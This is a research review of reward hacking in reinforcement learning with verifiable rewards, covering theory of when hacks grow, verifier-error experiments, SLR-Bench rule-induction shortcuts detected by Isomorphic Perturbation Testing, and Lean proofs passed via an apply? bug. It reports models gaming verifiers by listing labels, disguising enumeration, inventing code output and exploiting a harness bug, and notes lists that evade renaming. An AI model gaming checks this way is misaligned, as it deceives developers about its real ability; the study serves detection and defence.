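Gaps also differ in how many prompts the same wrong answer earns reward on. The pandas patch that ignored the "into" option earns reward on one task, whereas listing the labels earns it on every puzzle whose verifier checks only labels. This difference has a large effect on training.

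### When reward rises and correctness falls

To find out when training makes things worse, Moya and colleagues model it as gradient flow, in which the model's parameters move continuously in the direction that raises p fastest. This idealisation leaves out the randomness of sampling and the jumps between updates. Under it, acceptance never falls. A dot marks a rate of change, so ṗ is the rate at which acceptance rises.

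The probability of a correct answer is p_G = p(1 − q). Its rate of change is therefore

ṗ_G = (1 − q)ṗ − pq̇

The first term is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more answers, some of them correct. The second is the correctness lost because accepted errors make up a growing part of what it accepts. Proposition 3.1 states that training passes through two moments, the later one with higher reward and lower correctness, if and only if at some moment

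pq̇ > (1 − q)ṗ

This is reward hacking as Skalse and colleagues define it, with both policies taken from a single training run. The condition doesn't need a separate clause for rising reward, because correctness can fall only if the parameters move, and under gradient flow they move only when acceptance is rising.

A rising hacked share doesn't by itself satisfy the condition. If the model with 60 correct answers and 5 accepted errors moves to 70 correct answers and 20 accepted errors, its hacked share rises from 8% to 22%, but it also answers more questions correctly. If it instead moves to 40 correct answers and 50 accepted errors, its hacked share rises to 56% and it answers fewer questions correctly. Average reward after the change is 0.90 in both cases.

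Proposition 3.2 gives the condition for the hacked share itself to grow. Write s_G for the direction in parameter space that raises the logarithm of p_G fastest, and define s_H and s_N in the same way for accepted errors and rejected answers. If all three groups have some probability, the hacked share grows if and only if

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The dot product in the first term is positive when its two directions broadly agree and negative when they broadly oppose each other.

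Moya and colleagues call the second term hack bias. Accepted errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of the accepted answers, so training reinforces them more strongly as they become more common. The bias is never negative, and it creates a feedback loop because a larger q strengthens it as long as the three directions stay the same.

The first term, correctness-to-hack leakage, measures whether moving in the direction s_G − s_N, from rejected answers towards correct ones, also favours accepted errors over correct answers. Suppose a programming model gets fewer rejections mainly by handling the listed test inputs. Code that special-cases those inputs then benefits more than general code does, so leakage is positive. If the model instead gets fewer rejections by understanding the problem better, general code benefits more, so leakage is negative and can outweigh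 the hack bias.

The condition describes one moment only. The directions change as the model changes, so a share that is growing now may shrink later.

### An example with three answers

Consider one prompt with three possible answers: one correct, one accepted error and one rejected. Each has its own logit, a number that training can adjust freely, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

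Pr(S) = exp(θ_S) / (exp(θ_G) + exp(θ_H) + exp(θ_N))

In this model, leakage is always −1 and hack bias is 2q. The growth condition is then 2q − 1 > 0, or q > 1/2, so the accepted error becomes more likely relative to the correct answer only if it is already the more likely of the two.

Suppose that the probabilities are 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. Acceptance is 0.70 and the hacked share is 0.86. The gradient of the reward moves the logits and probabilities at these rates:

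| Answer | Probability | Change in logit | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.10 | +0.030 | −0.0018 |
| Accepted error | 0.60 | +0.180 | +0.0792 |
| Rejected | 0.30 | −0.210 | −0.0774 |

Reward rises at a rate of 0.0774 while correctness falls at 0.0018. The correct answer loses probability even though the verifier rewards it and its logit rises. Under a softmax, an answer gains probability only if its logit rises faster than the average rate for all the logits, weighted by probability. Here the correct answer's logit rises at 0.030, below the average rate of 0.048.

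Correctness can rise at first even when the hacked share is above one half. Suppose the correct, hacked and rejected answers start with probabilities of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. The hacked share is 0.60 and growing, but correctness also rises, at a rate of 0.032, because both accepted answers gain probability from the rejected one. Under the same equations, the correct answer peaks at a probability of about 0.28, then declines as the rejected answer runs out. A developer who checked correctness only early in this run would see steady improvement.

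### One trick for many prompts

A language model uses the same parameters to answer every prompt, so an update that makes a trick more likely on one prompt can make it more likely on thousands of others.

Li and colleagues use a known formula to split the change in an answer's probability into contributions from every prompt in the training set. If the model tries a trick on a prompt whose verifier accepts it, the update there pushes the trick up everywhere. If the verifier rejects it, the trick scores below the average for that prompt, and the update pushes it down everywhere. Each push is stronger on prompts where the model is more likely to try the trick. In the simplest case, where the model is equally likely to try it on every prompt, the net push from sharing is roughly proportional to

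u − p

where u, the trick's universality, is the fraction of prompts that accept it, and p is the model's current rate of acceptance. A trick that 80% of prompts accept gains while the model passes half the time, and comes under pressure once the model passes 90% of the time.

Sharing across prompts can therefore let a trick grow even when it starts out very rare. Suppose that the verifier accepts the same trick on 100 prompts, that an update on one prompt carries over fully to the others, and that the 100 correct answers have nothing in common. Only updates on its own prompt reinforce a correct answer, but updates on all 100 prompts reinforce the trick. By Li and colleagues' formula, the trick gains on a correct answer of probability 0.40 once its own probability exceeds 0.40/100, or 0.004. With separate logits for each prompt, that probability would need to exceed 0.40.

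This is an extreme case, because correct answers usually have something in common. For example, a model that learns to carry digits gets better at every sum that requires carrying. Whether a model learns a trick instead of the skill the designers wanted depends on how much more widely the trick transfers.

Moya and colleagues tested their conditions in a simulation with eight prompts, 48 possible answers per prompt, and four parameters shared across all of them. In their main setup, the growth condition initially held for any hacked share above 0.25. When the share started at 0.1, correctness and reward both improved. When it started at 0.3, correctness improved and then declined, and at 0.5 it declined throughout. They then kept the starting share at 0.3 and changed only the features of the rejected answers. This changed the leakage, and correctness declined early, late or not at all. The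 same accepted errors can therefore be harmful or harmless, depending on the features of the answers the verifier rejects.

They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for its last two digits, so copying the hint always earned the reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The setup made this outcome more likely, because the hint supplied the trick and the model had first learned from equal numbers of correct answers and wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The experiment shows that a trick that works on every prompt can almost completely displace correct answers, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary training.

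### Random and systematic errors

Several studies have found that RLVR tolerates a lot of verifier error. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse a verifier that errs at random, accepting each correct answer with one fixed probability and each wrong answer with another. Let J be the first probability minus the second. Under GRPO, the probability b of a wrong answer then changes at the rate

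ḃ = −η(J/σ)b²(1 − b)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything else in the formula is positive, so the direction depends only on the sign of J. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones has J = 0.5, and wrong answers eventually die out. More noise makes training slower without changing where it ends. Rad and colleagues confirmed the change of direction at J = 0 by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks.

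Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on short Python problems and sometimes reversed every test result for a whole group of answers. With reversals in up to 20% of groups, the final score was within 1 percentage point of the 89.0% reached without noise. At 30% it was 2 points lower. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Training tolerates this noise because reversing all the rewards in a group reverses the sign of every advantage, so at 20% noise the average advantage keeps its direction and 60% of its size.

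Neither result is much evidence about verifier gaps, where the verifier accepts the same wrong answers every time. Plesner and colleagues redrew the noise each time a prompt came up, and they note that their controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots. If J is calculated only from a correct answer and an accepted error, it is 1 − 1 = 0, and the verifier provides no pressure against the error.

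Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared systematic and random verifier errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They call an error systematic if it depends on the prompt and the answer, and random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can compute the true result, and built specific errors into the verifier. The table gives the percentage of new sums that each model answered correctly after training.

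| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts any result within 10% of the true one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
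| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The verifier did little harm when it systematically rejected correct answers, because the models learned to avoid the formatting mark. It did much more harm when it systematically accepted wrong answers. With the 10% tolerance, it soon accepted nearly every answer, so the advantages shrank towards zero and learning stalled.

The two keywords show that similar gaps can lead to very different outcomes, because the reward for a word also reinforces everything that comes with it. The models could have solved the sum and added the word. They did roughly that with "Certainly", opening with the word and then reasoning mostly correctly. With "python", they wrote code, never ran it, and made up its output.

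Egashira and colleagues measure a phrase's conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing the phrase would earn from an error-free verifier. A negative value means that these answers tend to be worse than the rest. Rewarding phrases with a negative value did the most damage if the phrases were common before training. Rewarding "reason step by", which appeared in 12.8% of the untrained model's answers, left the model with only 2% of its answers correct. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but appeared in 5.9% of the untrained model's answers, and the model trained with it reached 89%.

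The verifier's error rate before training did not predict how well the models turned out. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of results the verifier accepted, so that it tolerated errors on only one side of the true value. The verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models ended up worse. They suggest that the one-sided range taught the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

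### Inherited or amplified

These findings have led to two explanations for the wrong answers that verifiers accept. One is that a trained model inherits these errors from the base model (the model before reinforcement learning), and the other is that reinforcement learning amplifies them.

The theoretical case for inheritance starts from a common variant of RLVR that penalizes moving away from the base model. The best policy under that objective multiplies the base model's probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, which Li and colleagues describe as a filter. If the base model gives a correct answer 30% of the time, an accepted error 10% and a rejected answer 60%, strong training leads towards 75% correct answers and 25% accepted errors. Errors make up 25% of the accepted answers on that prompt both before and after training.

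The overall hacked share can still rise under a perfect filter. Suppose a model answers an easy prompt correctly 90% of the time with no accepted errors, and answers a hard prompt correctly 5% of the time and with an accepted error another 5%. Accepted errors make up 5% of all its accepted answers. If training raises acceptance to 100% on both prompts, the hard prompt contributes as many accepted answers as the easy one, and the overall hacked share rises to 25%, even though the ratio of accepted errors to correct answers hasn't increased on either prompt. Some reports of amplification could reflect this effect, so Li and colleagues calculate the hacked share for each prompt and then average the results.

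*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* provides the best experimental evidence for inheritance. It trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 Python tasks for 400 steps, with five repetitions. One copy was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing about a hundred stricter tests per task. The share of the first copy's rewarded programs that failed the strict tests stayed almost flat, at 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. It should have grown if that copy had learned to exploit the original tests. Those tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but on new tasks the two copies finished 0.2 points apart. The untrained model already produced the same characteristic wrong outputs.

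About half of the flagged programs were actually wrong. The others failed for reasons such as time limits or faults in the strict tests. The study's claims are limited to the small models, short tasks and short training it covers.

Khalifa and colleagues found that tampering, though rare in the imitation examples, spread to nearly all of one model's answers. This result concerns how a rewarded habit spreads, not how a verifier gap works. The starting share of cheats still mattered. With the number of imitation examples fixed at 2,000, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% cheating when 5% of the examples were cheats, and at a much higher rate when 10% or 20% were.

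Li and colleagues propose that the accounts conflict because the studies used different kinds of error. The wrong programs in the weak-tests study each worked on one task, whereas editing test.py worked on every puzzle. To test this, they trained a tiny network (101,706 parameters) on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. There are only 100 possible two-digit answers, so they could compute the exact probability of each one throughout training. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct product and one chosen wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the number of accepted errors constant.

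Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the answers the verifier accepted on an average problem. Training reduced this to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer. When all 64 problems shared the same wrong answer, the figure after training averaged 16.0%, but it ranged from 2% to 56% across ten runs, so this setting alone doesn't show that training amplifies shared errors. A higher learning rate gave clearer evidence, with the shared error growing in all ten runs. GRPO, which samples answers as real training does, reduced errors shared by few problems and greatly increased errors shared by most problems.

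Li and colleagues then gave each problem its own copy of the network, and the effect of universality disappeared. This is strong evidence that shared parameters cause the effect, at least in this network. It is less certain that universality explains the earlier disagreement, because nobody has measured it in those studies, and errors held steady in the weak-tests study instead of shrinking as they did in the multiplication network. The base model also matters. If it almost never produces a trick on the prompts where the verifier rejects it, training on those prompts barely reduces the trick, and even an error that the verifier accepts on only some prompts can survive.

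Neither account holds in general. Scattered errors seem to persist or shrink, at least in small models, but an error that the verifier accepts almost everywhere can take over if the model already produces it sometimes. Egashira and colleagues found that rewarding the word "python" had no effect on a model that never wrote it during training.

The number of wrong answers a verifier accepts can be a poor guide to which gap a developer should close first. Li and colleagues trained one network with a verifier that accepted both a wrong answer shared across problems and separate wrong answers for each problem, then compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted errors. The network reached 98.7% accuracy when they removed the shared answer and 90.9% when they removed the separate ones. At a higher learning rate, the difference grew to 38 percentage points. The average reward was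 at least 0.973 after either repair, so a developer could not have told from the training curve which repair worked better.

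## Rule induction: listing the examples instead of finding the rule

Rule induction means working out a general rule from labelled examples. Someone who learns that a plant with purple leaves is toxic and a plant with green leaves is safe might infer that purple-leaved plants are toxic, and could then make a prediction about an untested plant. The usual verifier for such tasks checks whether the proposed rule gives every example its correct label. A model can pass that check by repeating the labels from the question. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* that one of OpenAI's smaller models did this on 368 of 1,000 tasks.

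### Eastbound and westbound trains

The tasks come from SLR-Bench, a benchmark that Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SLR* for testing and training language models on rule induction. Each task describes a few trains, each with one or more cars. The cars have attributes such as colour, length and wall type. Some trains are eastbound and the others westbound, and the model must write a rule that picks out the eastbound ones.

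A program generates each task by choosing a hidden rule, then creating random trains and labelling them with the rule until it has equal numbers of eastbound and westbound trains. The tasks get harder over 20 levels, from two trains and a rule with one condition at level 1 to 32 trains and a rule with five conditions at level 20. In the first five levels, each westbound train differs from an eastbound one only in the attributes that matter, which makes the pattern easier to spot. The test set has 50 tasks per level, in four tiers of 250 tasks each: basic, easy, medium and hard.

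The model writes its rule in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. In the example Helff and colleagues give, train0 has a red car called car0 and goes east, while train1 has a blue car called car1 and goes west. The intended rule is

eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).

The symbol ":-" means "if", the comma means "and", and a capital letter stands for any object. In words, a train is eastbound if it has a car and that car is red. The shortcut is

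eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).

These statements repeat the labels from the question. They don't mention colour, and they give no prediction for a third train.

### What the verifier accepts

A verifier can't simply compare the model's rule with the hidden one, because the same rule can take many forms. The conditions can come in a different order, for example, or the variables can have different names. The verifier therefore runs the answer as a program. Let B be the facts about the trains and H the model's answer. The verifier accepts H if

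B ∪ H ⊨ eastbound(t) for every eastbound train t, and

B ∪ H ⊭ eastbound(t) for every westbound train t,

where ⊨ means "logically implies". This is extensional verification. The extension of a term is the set of things it applies to, and the verifier checks only whether the answer picks out the right set of trains from the list.

Prolog treats whatever it can't prove as false. The single statement "eastbound(train0)" passes because Prolog can prove that train0 is eastbound but can't prove that train1 is. A model that lists labels instead of finding the rule needs to list only the eastbound trains.

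In *SLR*, Helff and colleagues presented the tolerance for different forms as an advantage and described the judge as perfect. But the judge's extensional verification doesn't enforce two instructions in the paper's sample prompt, which are to write a rule of the form "eastbound(Train) :- Body" and to aim for the shortest correct one. A bare list of trains has no body, and it gets longer with every eastbound train.

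Helff and colleagues found two kinds of list. They call the simpler kind blatant enumeration. GPT-5 mini answered one task with

eastbound(train0). eastbound(train1). … eastbound(train9).

The other kind, obfuscated enumeration, has the form of a rule. GPT-5 answered another task with

eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, car0_1); … ; has_car(T, car10_1).

The semicolon means "or". This answer has a variable on the left, a body on the right and a permitted predicate, so a verifier that enforced the required form would still accept it. But each car belongs to only one train, so "the train that has car0_1" can only mean train0. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded concealment. A simpler explanation is that the prompt required a rule with a body, and we can't tell from the answer alone what the model was trying to do.

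### Isomorphic Perturbation Testing

Both kinds of list depend on the names of particular trains or cars, and these names have nothing to do with which way a train goes. Helff and colleagues introduced Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT), which uses this fact to detect lists.

The model answers the task once. A program runs the answer on the original task, which is the extensional check. It then renames every train and car, leaves the colours, lengths and other attributes unchanged, and runs the same answer on the renamed task. This second check is called isomorphic verification because the two tasks have the same structure. IPT counts an answer as a shortcut if it passes the extensional check but fails the isomorphic one.

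In the two-train example, train0 and its red car become t1 and c1, and train1 and its blue car become t2 and c2. The results for four possible answers are as follows.

| Answer | Original names | New names | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A train is eastbound if it has a red car | Pass | Pass | Solved |
| train0 is eastbound | Pass | Fail: nothing implies that t1 is eastbound | Shortcut |
| A train is eastbound if it has car0 | Pass | Fail: no train has a car called car0 | Shortcut |
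| A train is eastbound if it has a blue car | Fail | Fail | Ordinary error |

The model never sees the new names, so it can't adapt its answer to them. IPT needs only the model's answer, so researchers can apply it to commercial models whose weights and reasoning they can't inspect. The same research group, AIML-TUDA at the Technical University of Darmstadt, has an online tool called *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)* that runs both checks on any answer a visitor enters. SLR-Bench now includes both checks for every task.

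### Which models listed the trains

Helff and colleagues gave each model one attempt at each of the 1,000 tasks. The table shows how many shortcuts IPT found among the 250 tasks in each tier. The last column gives the percentage of hard tasks the model solved, meaning its answer passed the isomorphic check.

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total | Hard tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
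| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 50 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 83 | 44 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 32 | 23 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 368 | 3 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 13 | 2 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Eight other models produced no shortcuts: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.5, the chat version of GPT-5, and three sizes of Mistral's Ministral 3.

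The paper's text and table give slightly different shortcut counts, but the differences are too small to matter. For GPT-5 mini at high effort, the text gives 84 shortcuts, while the table entries add up to 83. The text also gives 40 shortcuts in the first ten levels and 458 in the last ten, while the table gives 41 and 459.

Listing was far more common on the medium and hard tasks, which suggests that models fall back on it when they can't find a rule. GPT-5 nano produced 368 of the 500 shortcuts, but GPT-5 mini also listed more often on the medium and hard tasks, at both medium and high effort.

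An extensional verifier would have ranked GPT-5 nano first on the hard tasks, although that model found the fewest rules. GPT-5 nano solved 3% of these tasks and listed trains on another 74%, so it would have scored 77%, compared with 68% for GPT-5 mini at high effort and about 50% for GPT-5. GPT-5 nano's hacked share was about 44% over all the tasks and 96% on the hard ones. The leaderboard in *SLR* gives it only 2% on the hard tier, so the leaderboard scores evidently came from a stricter check than the one Helff and colleagues described in that paper.

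Helff and colleagues also compared models by size, and propose that smaller models have a weaker grasp of what the task is for, while larger ones deliberately resort to listing when a task is too hard for them. The counts don't test either idea. OLMo 3 7B, a small model, solved almost nothing beyond the easy tier but never listed the trains.

### Is RLVR the cause?

Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained with RLVR. They found shortcuts only in models they classify as RLVR-trained, not in those they classify as trained without it. For OpenAI's models, this classification is a presumption, which the paper's table marks with brackets.

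The classification of Ministral 3 is doubtful too. According to Mistral's report, *Ministral 3* (2026), each size comes in an instruct version and a reasoning version. Mistral trained the instruct version on example answers and on comparisons between pairs of answers. For the reasoning version, it also used GRPO on mathematics, code and visual problems. The report says the GRPO stage follows the recipe in *Magistral* (2025), where a rule-based program checks mathematical answers and tests check code. *Magistral* calls this method RLVR.

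Helff and colleagues don't specify which version of Ministral they tested, but they describe it as a reasoning model trained without RLVR. If they used the reasoning version, then three RLVR-trained models took no shortcuts, which counts against their conclusion. If they used the instruct version, it was trained without RLVR, as they say, but they have no example of a reasoning model trained without RLVR, so the difference between the groups could come from long reasoning as easily as from RLVR.

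Another, less interesting explanation for Ministral's zero is that most of the 14-billion-parameter model's failures were answers that weren't valid Prolog. Only half of its answers were valid, and nearly all of those solved the task.

The OLMo models provide a cleaner comparison because their developers publish how they train them. OLMo 3.1 32B had the same training as OLMo 3 32B but with more RLVR, and it produced 13 shortcuts where OLMo 3 had produced none. Helff and colleagues take this as a sign that further optimisation leads the model to discover the shortcut and then reinforces it. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but it comes from a single pair of models. OLMo 3.1 also solved fewer of the basic tasks, 81% compared with 99% for OLMo 3, so the longer training changed more than its tendency to list examples.

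### Training one model with each verifier

To test causation directly, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on SLR-Bench. Both runs used the standard OLMo 3 procedure and differed only in the verifier. One copy earned reward for passing the extensional check and the other for passing the isomorphic check. Each run lasted about 500 steps and took 64 processors about 48 hours. Throughout both runs, the researchers recorded the reward each verifier would give, up to a maximum of 10.

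In the extensional run, the two rewards rose together until about step 250. The extensional reward then kept climbing while the isomorphic reward levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart. If each answer earned either 0 or 10, that gap would mean about 35% of the model's answers were lists. In the isomorphic run, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

The pattern fits Li and colleagues' account of tricks that work on many prompts. An extensional verifier accepts a list on every task, so the trick has a universality of 1, and training makes the model use it more often until it passes every task. Under an isomorphic verifier, which never accepts a list, training always makes the model use the trick less often. The account doesn't explain why the split began at step 250, but a trick that starts out rare can take a long time to become visible.

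The isomorphic reward levelled off without falling, so this run doesn't meet Skalse and colleagues' strict definition of reward hacking, which requires the true reward to fall. But the model's hacked share grew, and it stopped getting better at finding rules. One possible reason is that under GRPO, once most answers to a hard task pass by listing the trains, a real rule earns little or no advantage over them.

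This experiment, the paper's strongest evidence, shows that training on these tasks with an extensional verifier can produce listing, and that changing the verifier can prevent it. However, it consists of one run per verifier on one small model, and Helff and colleagues caution that larger models may behave differently. It also doesn't show how GPT-5 nano came to list examples, since OpenAI hasn't published the tasks and verifiers used in training. The released OLMo 3 7B, which went through RLVR on other tasks, produced no lists. The risk therefore seems to depend on whether the training tasks reward listing or something close to it.

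### What the later leaderboard adds

The same group's online table, AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, extends the results to 56 entries, counting each effort setting of a model separately. Thirty entries have no shortcuts, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Another 12 have only one to three shortcuts in 1,000 tasks.

OpenAI's models, including its open-weight GPT-OSS series, account for 1,111 of the 1,143 shortcuts on the leaderboard. The highest count for any other developer's model is 13, for OLMo 3.1. Counts also vary widely among OpenAI's own models, with 140 for o3 Mini, 6 for o4 Mini and none for GPT-5.4 Mini. If RLVR were enough to cause listing, it should be much more common among reasoning models. A likelier cause is something particular to how OpenAI trained some of its models, perhaps a set of tasks with extensional verifiers, though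 nobody outside the company can check this.

Difficulty alone doesn't cause it either. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, at its default setting, solved none of the hard tasks and listed no trains. Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 54% of the hard tasks, slightly more than GPT-5, also listed none. Both models failed on many tasks where a list would have passed the extensional check.

The leaderboard also complicates the paper's claim that extra reasoning helps a model find ways around the verifier. Helff and colleagues drew this conclusion after GPT-5 mini produced more shortcuts at each higher effort setting. They also observed that shortcuts were concentrated among the answers with the longest reasoning, but this is weak evidence by itself, because hard tasks lead to long reasoning whether or not the model lists the examples. Running the same model on the same tasks at different settings is a better test,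 and the leaderboard has five models with all three settings.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0 | 32 | 83 |
| GPT-5 nano | 70 | 368 | 325 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 4 | 57 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Shortcuts keep increasing only for GPT-5 mini. The fall for GPT-5 nano is misleading because 15% of its answers at high effort were invalid Prolog, compared with 1% at medium effort, and an invalid answer can't count as a shortcut. Among valid answers that didn't solve the task, the share that were lists rose from about 71% to about 96% for GPT-5 nano and from 11% to 61% for GPT-5 mini.

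GPT-OSS 120B is the real exception. Nearly all its answers were valid at both settings, and lists fell from 13% of its valid but unsuccessful answers at medium effort to less than 4% at high effort. It also solved more tasks at high effort, 67.5% compared with 55%. Extra reasoning made one model list less and two others list more, so it doesn't cause listing by itself, although it may increase listing in a model already prone to it.

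The leaderboard is undated, and its newest OpenAI entry is GPT-5.4 Mini. It includes no GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude models, so how often today's leading models list the examples is unknown.

### Lists that survive renaming

Renaming the trains detects a list only if the list uses their names. A model can also list the trains by describing them. Suppose there are four trains with one car each, and the hidden rule is "has a red car".

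| Train | Its car | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| train0 | red, short, full wall | East |
| train1 | red, long, railing | East |
| train2 | blue, short, full wall | West |
| train3 | blue, long, railing | West |

A model could answer that a train is eastbound if it has a car that is red, short and fully walled, or a car that is red, long and fitted with a railing. The first half describes train0 and the second describes train1. The answer contains no names, so it passes both checks, and IPT records the task as solved. But the answer isn't general, because it excludes a new train whose red car is short and has a railing, which is eastbound under the hidden rule.

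A list of this kind exists for every task in the benchmark. The hidden rule depends only on the trains' properties, so two trains with the same properties always have the same label, and a full description of each eastbound train will separate them from the westbound ones. Writing such a list takes more work than copying names, particularly on a hard task with 16 eastbound trains of several cars each, but a model can often leave out details as long as no westbound train fits what remains.

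The shortcut counts are therefore a minimum, and the accuracy figures are a maximum for how often the models found a general rule. *SLR* provides some indirect evidence about the size of the difference. Helff and colleagues found that 20% of the model-written rules they examined had eight or more conditions. They considered these rules too specific, yet 14% of them passed. Some of those that passed may be legitimate, because a hidden rule about several cars needs extra conditions to link each car to its train. Nobody has counted how many are lists of descriptions.

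The same weakness limits what the training experiment shows. A gap near zero in the isomorphic run means the model didn't learn to list names, but the gap would also have stayed at zero if the model had learned to list descriptions, because both rewards would have risen together. An isomorphic verifier accepts descriptions on every task, so if the model ever began to produce them, longer training could make them more common, by the same reasoning that applies to names.

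A limit on the length of the rule would make descriptions harder to use, and the prompt already asks for the shortest rule. The verifier could also try the answer on new trains, since the program that generates the tasks can label any number of them. But this test would sometimes penalize an honest answer. In the two-train example, "has a red car" and "has no blue car" both fit the facts and are equally simple, so the model can't determine which rule the program chose, yet the two rules give different labels to a train whose only car is green.

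Helff and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They tested only one kind of task, and they leave open whether models take similar shortcuts in mathematical or causal reasoning. IPT also doesn't show whether a model worked out in its reasoning that a list would pass or produced the list out of habit, and the researchers had no access to the GPT-5 models' reasoning.

IPT also can't find a shortcut until some model has learned to use it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes a complementary step, which is to fuzz the verifier before training by feeding it many generated answers and looking for wrong ones that it accepts. For SLR-Bench, a bare list of the eastbound trains would have exposed the gap.

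## Formal proofs: what a proof checker leaves unchecked

A rule-induction verifier tries an answer only on listed examples, so an answer can pass without being general. A formal proof of a theorem about every whole number, by contrast, must cover every whole number, and it must be precise enough for a program to check each step. Much of the research on AI and formal proof uses Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs.

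If Lean accepts a proof of a correctly stated theorem, the theorem is proved. When an incorrect solution is still marked correct, usually either the software around Lean reported success for a proof that Lean never checked, or the formal statement doesn't match the original problem.

### How Lean checks a proof

This very short theorem is adapted from an example in The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*:

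theorem small : 2 + 2 ≠ 5 := by decide

The statement is "2 + 2 ≠ 5". "decide" is a tactic, a command that builds a proof automatically, in this case by calculation. Lean processes the theorem in four steps.

1. The front end works out what the statement means, using the definitions in the file and in imported libraries, and turns it into an exact formal expression.
2. The tactics run and produce a proof term, which spells out the whole argument in Lean's basic logic.
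3. The kernel, a comparatively small program, checks that the proof term proves the expression.
4. If it does, Lean adds the theorem to its environment, the collection of definitions and theorems that later proofs can cite.

Tactics can be complicated and buggy without putting the result at risk, because the kernel rejects a faulty proof term regardless of what produced it. But the kernel accepts axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, though anyone can declare more, including false ones. An author can also write "sorry" in place of a missing argument. Lean then warns that the proof is incomplete and uses an axiom called sorryAx, which can prove anything, in place of the argument.

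To train a model, developers write a harness, a set of scripts that sends each proof to Lean and turns the response into a reward. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes two provers trained this way, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. Training used GRPO with 32 candidate proofs for each problem, and a proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean verified it. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), Lean's kernel certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. It doesn't certify the harness or the translation of the problem into Lean.

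### Proofs the kernel never saw

Surprisingly, the smaller DeepSeek prover solved 13 problems that the larger one had missed on PutnamBench, a set of 658 problems from a university mathematics competition. Ren and colleagues noticed that the smaller model often used functions for cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, and described this under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning".

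Rute (2025) reported on the Lean community's forum that at least three of DeepSeek's solutions, including two by the smaller model on PutnamBench, were invalid because they relied on a bug in Lean 4.9.0. The bug involved `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a theorem that would finish the current step. While the step remains unproved, `apply?` fills it with a hidden `sorry`, which Lean should warn about.

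Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, reduced the bug to a few lines:

theorem f : False := by
  have := Type*
  apply?

`False` is a statement that has no proof. The second line causes an error in universe levels, which Lean uses to track the size of its types. This error stops Lean before it adds the theorem to the environment, so Lean never warns about the `sorry`. `apply?` also suppresses the error message, so the user sees no errors or warnings even though Lean never added the theorem.

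One of the DeepSeek proofs concerns a grid of numbers and has to show that a × b ≤ n. The model rewrote both sides as cardinal numbers, which triggered the universe error. It then wrote `apply?` for the step a × b ≤ n, which was the whole statement it had to prove.

The kernel never received the theorem, so the mistake was not in the kernel. A harness that looked only for error messages would count the proof as correct. Rechecking with lean4checker, which sends every theorem in the environment through the kernel again, also found nothing wrong because, as Rute explained, the theorem wasn't there. The Lean developers fixed the bug in version 4.20.0.

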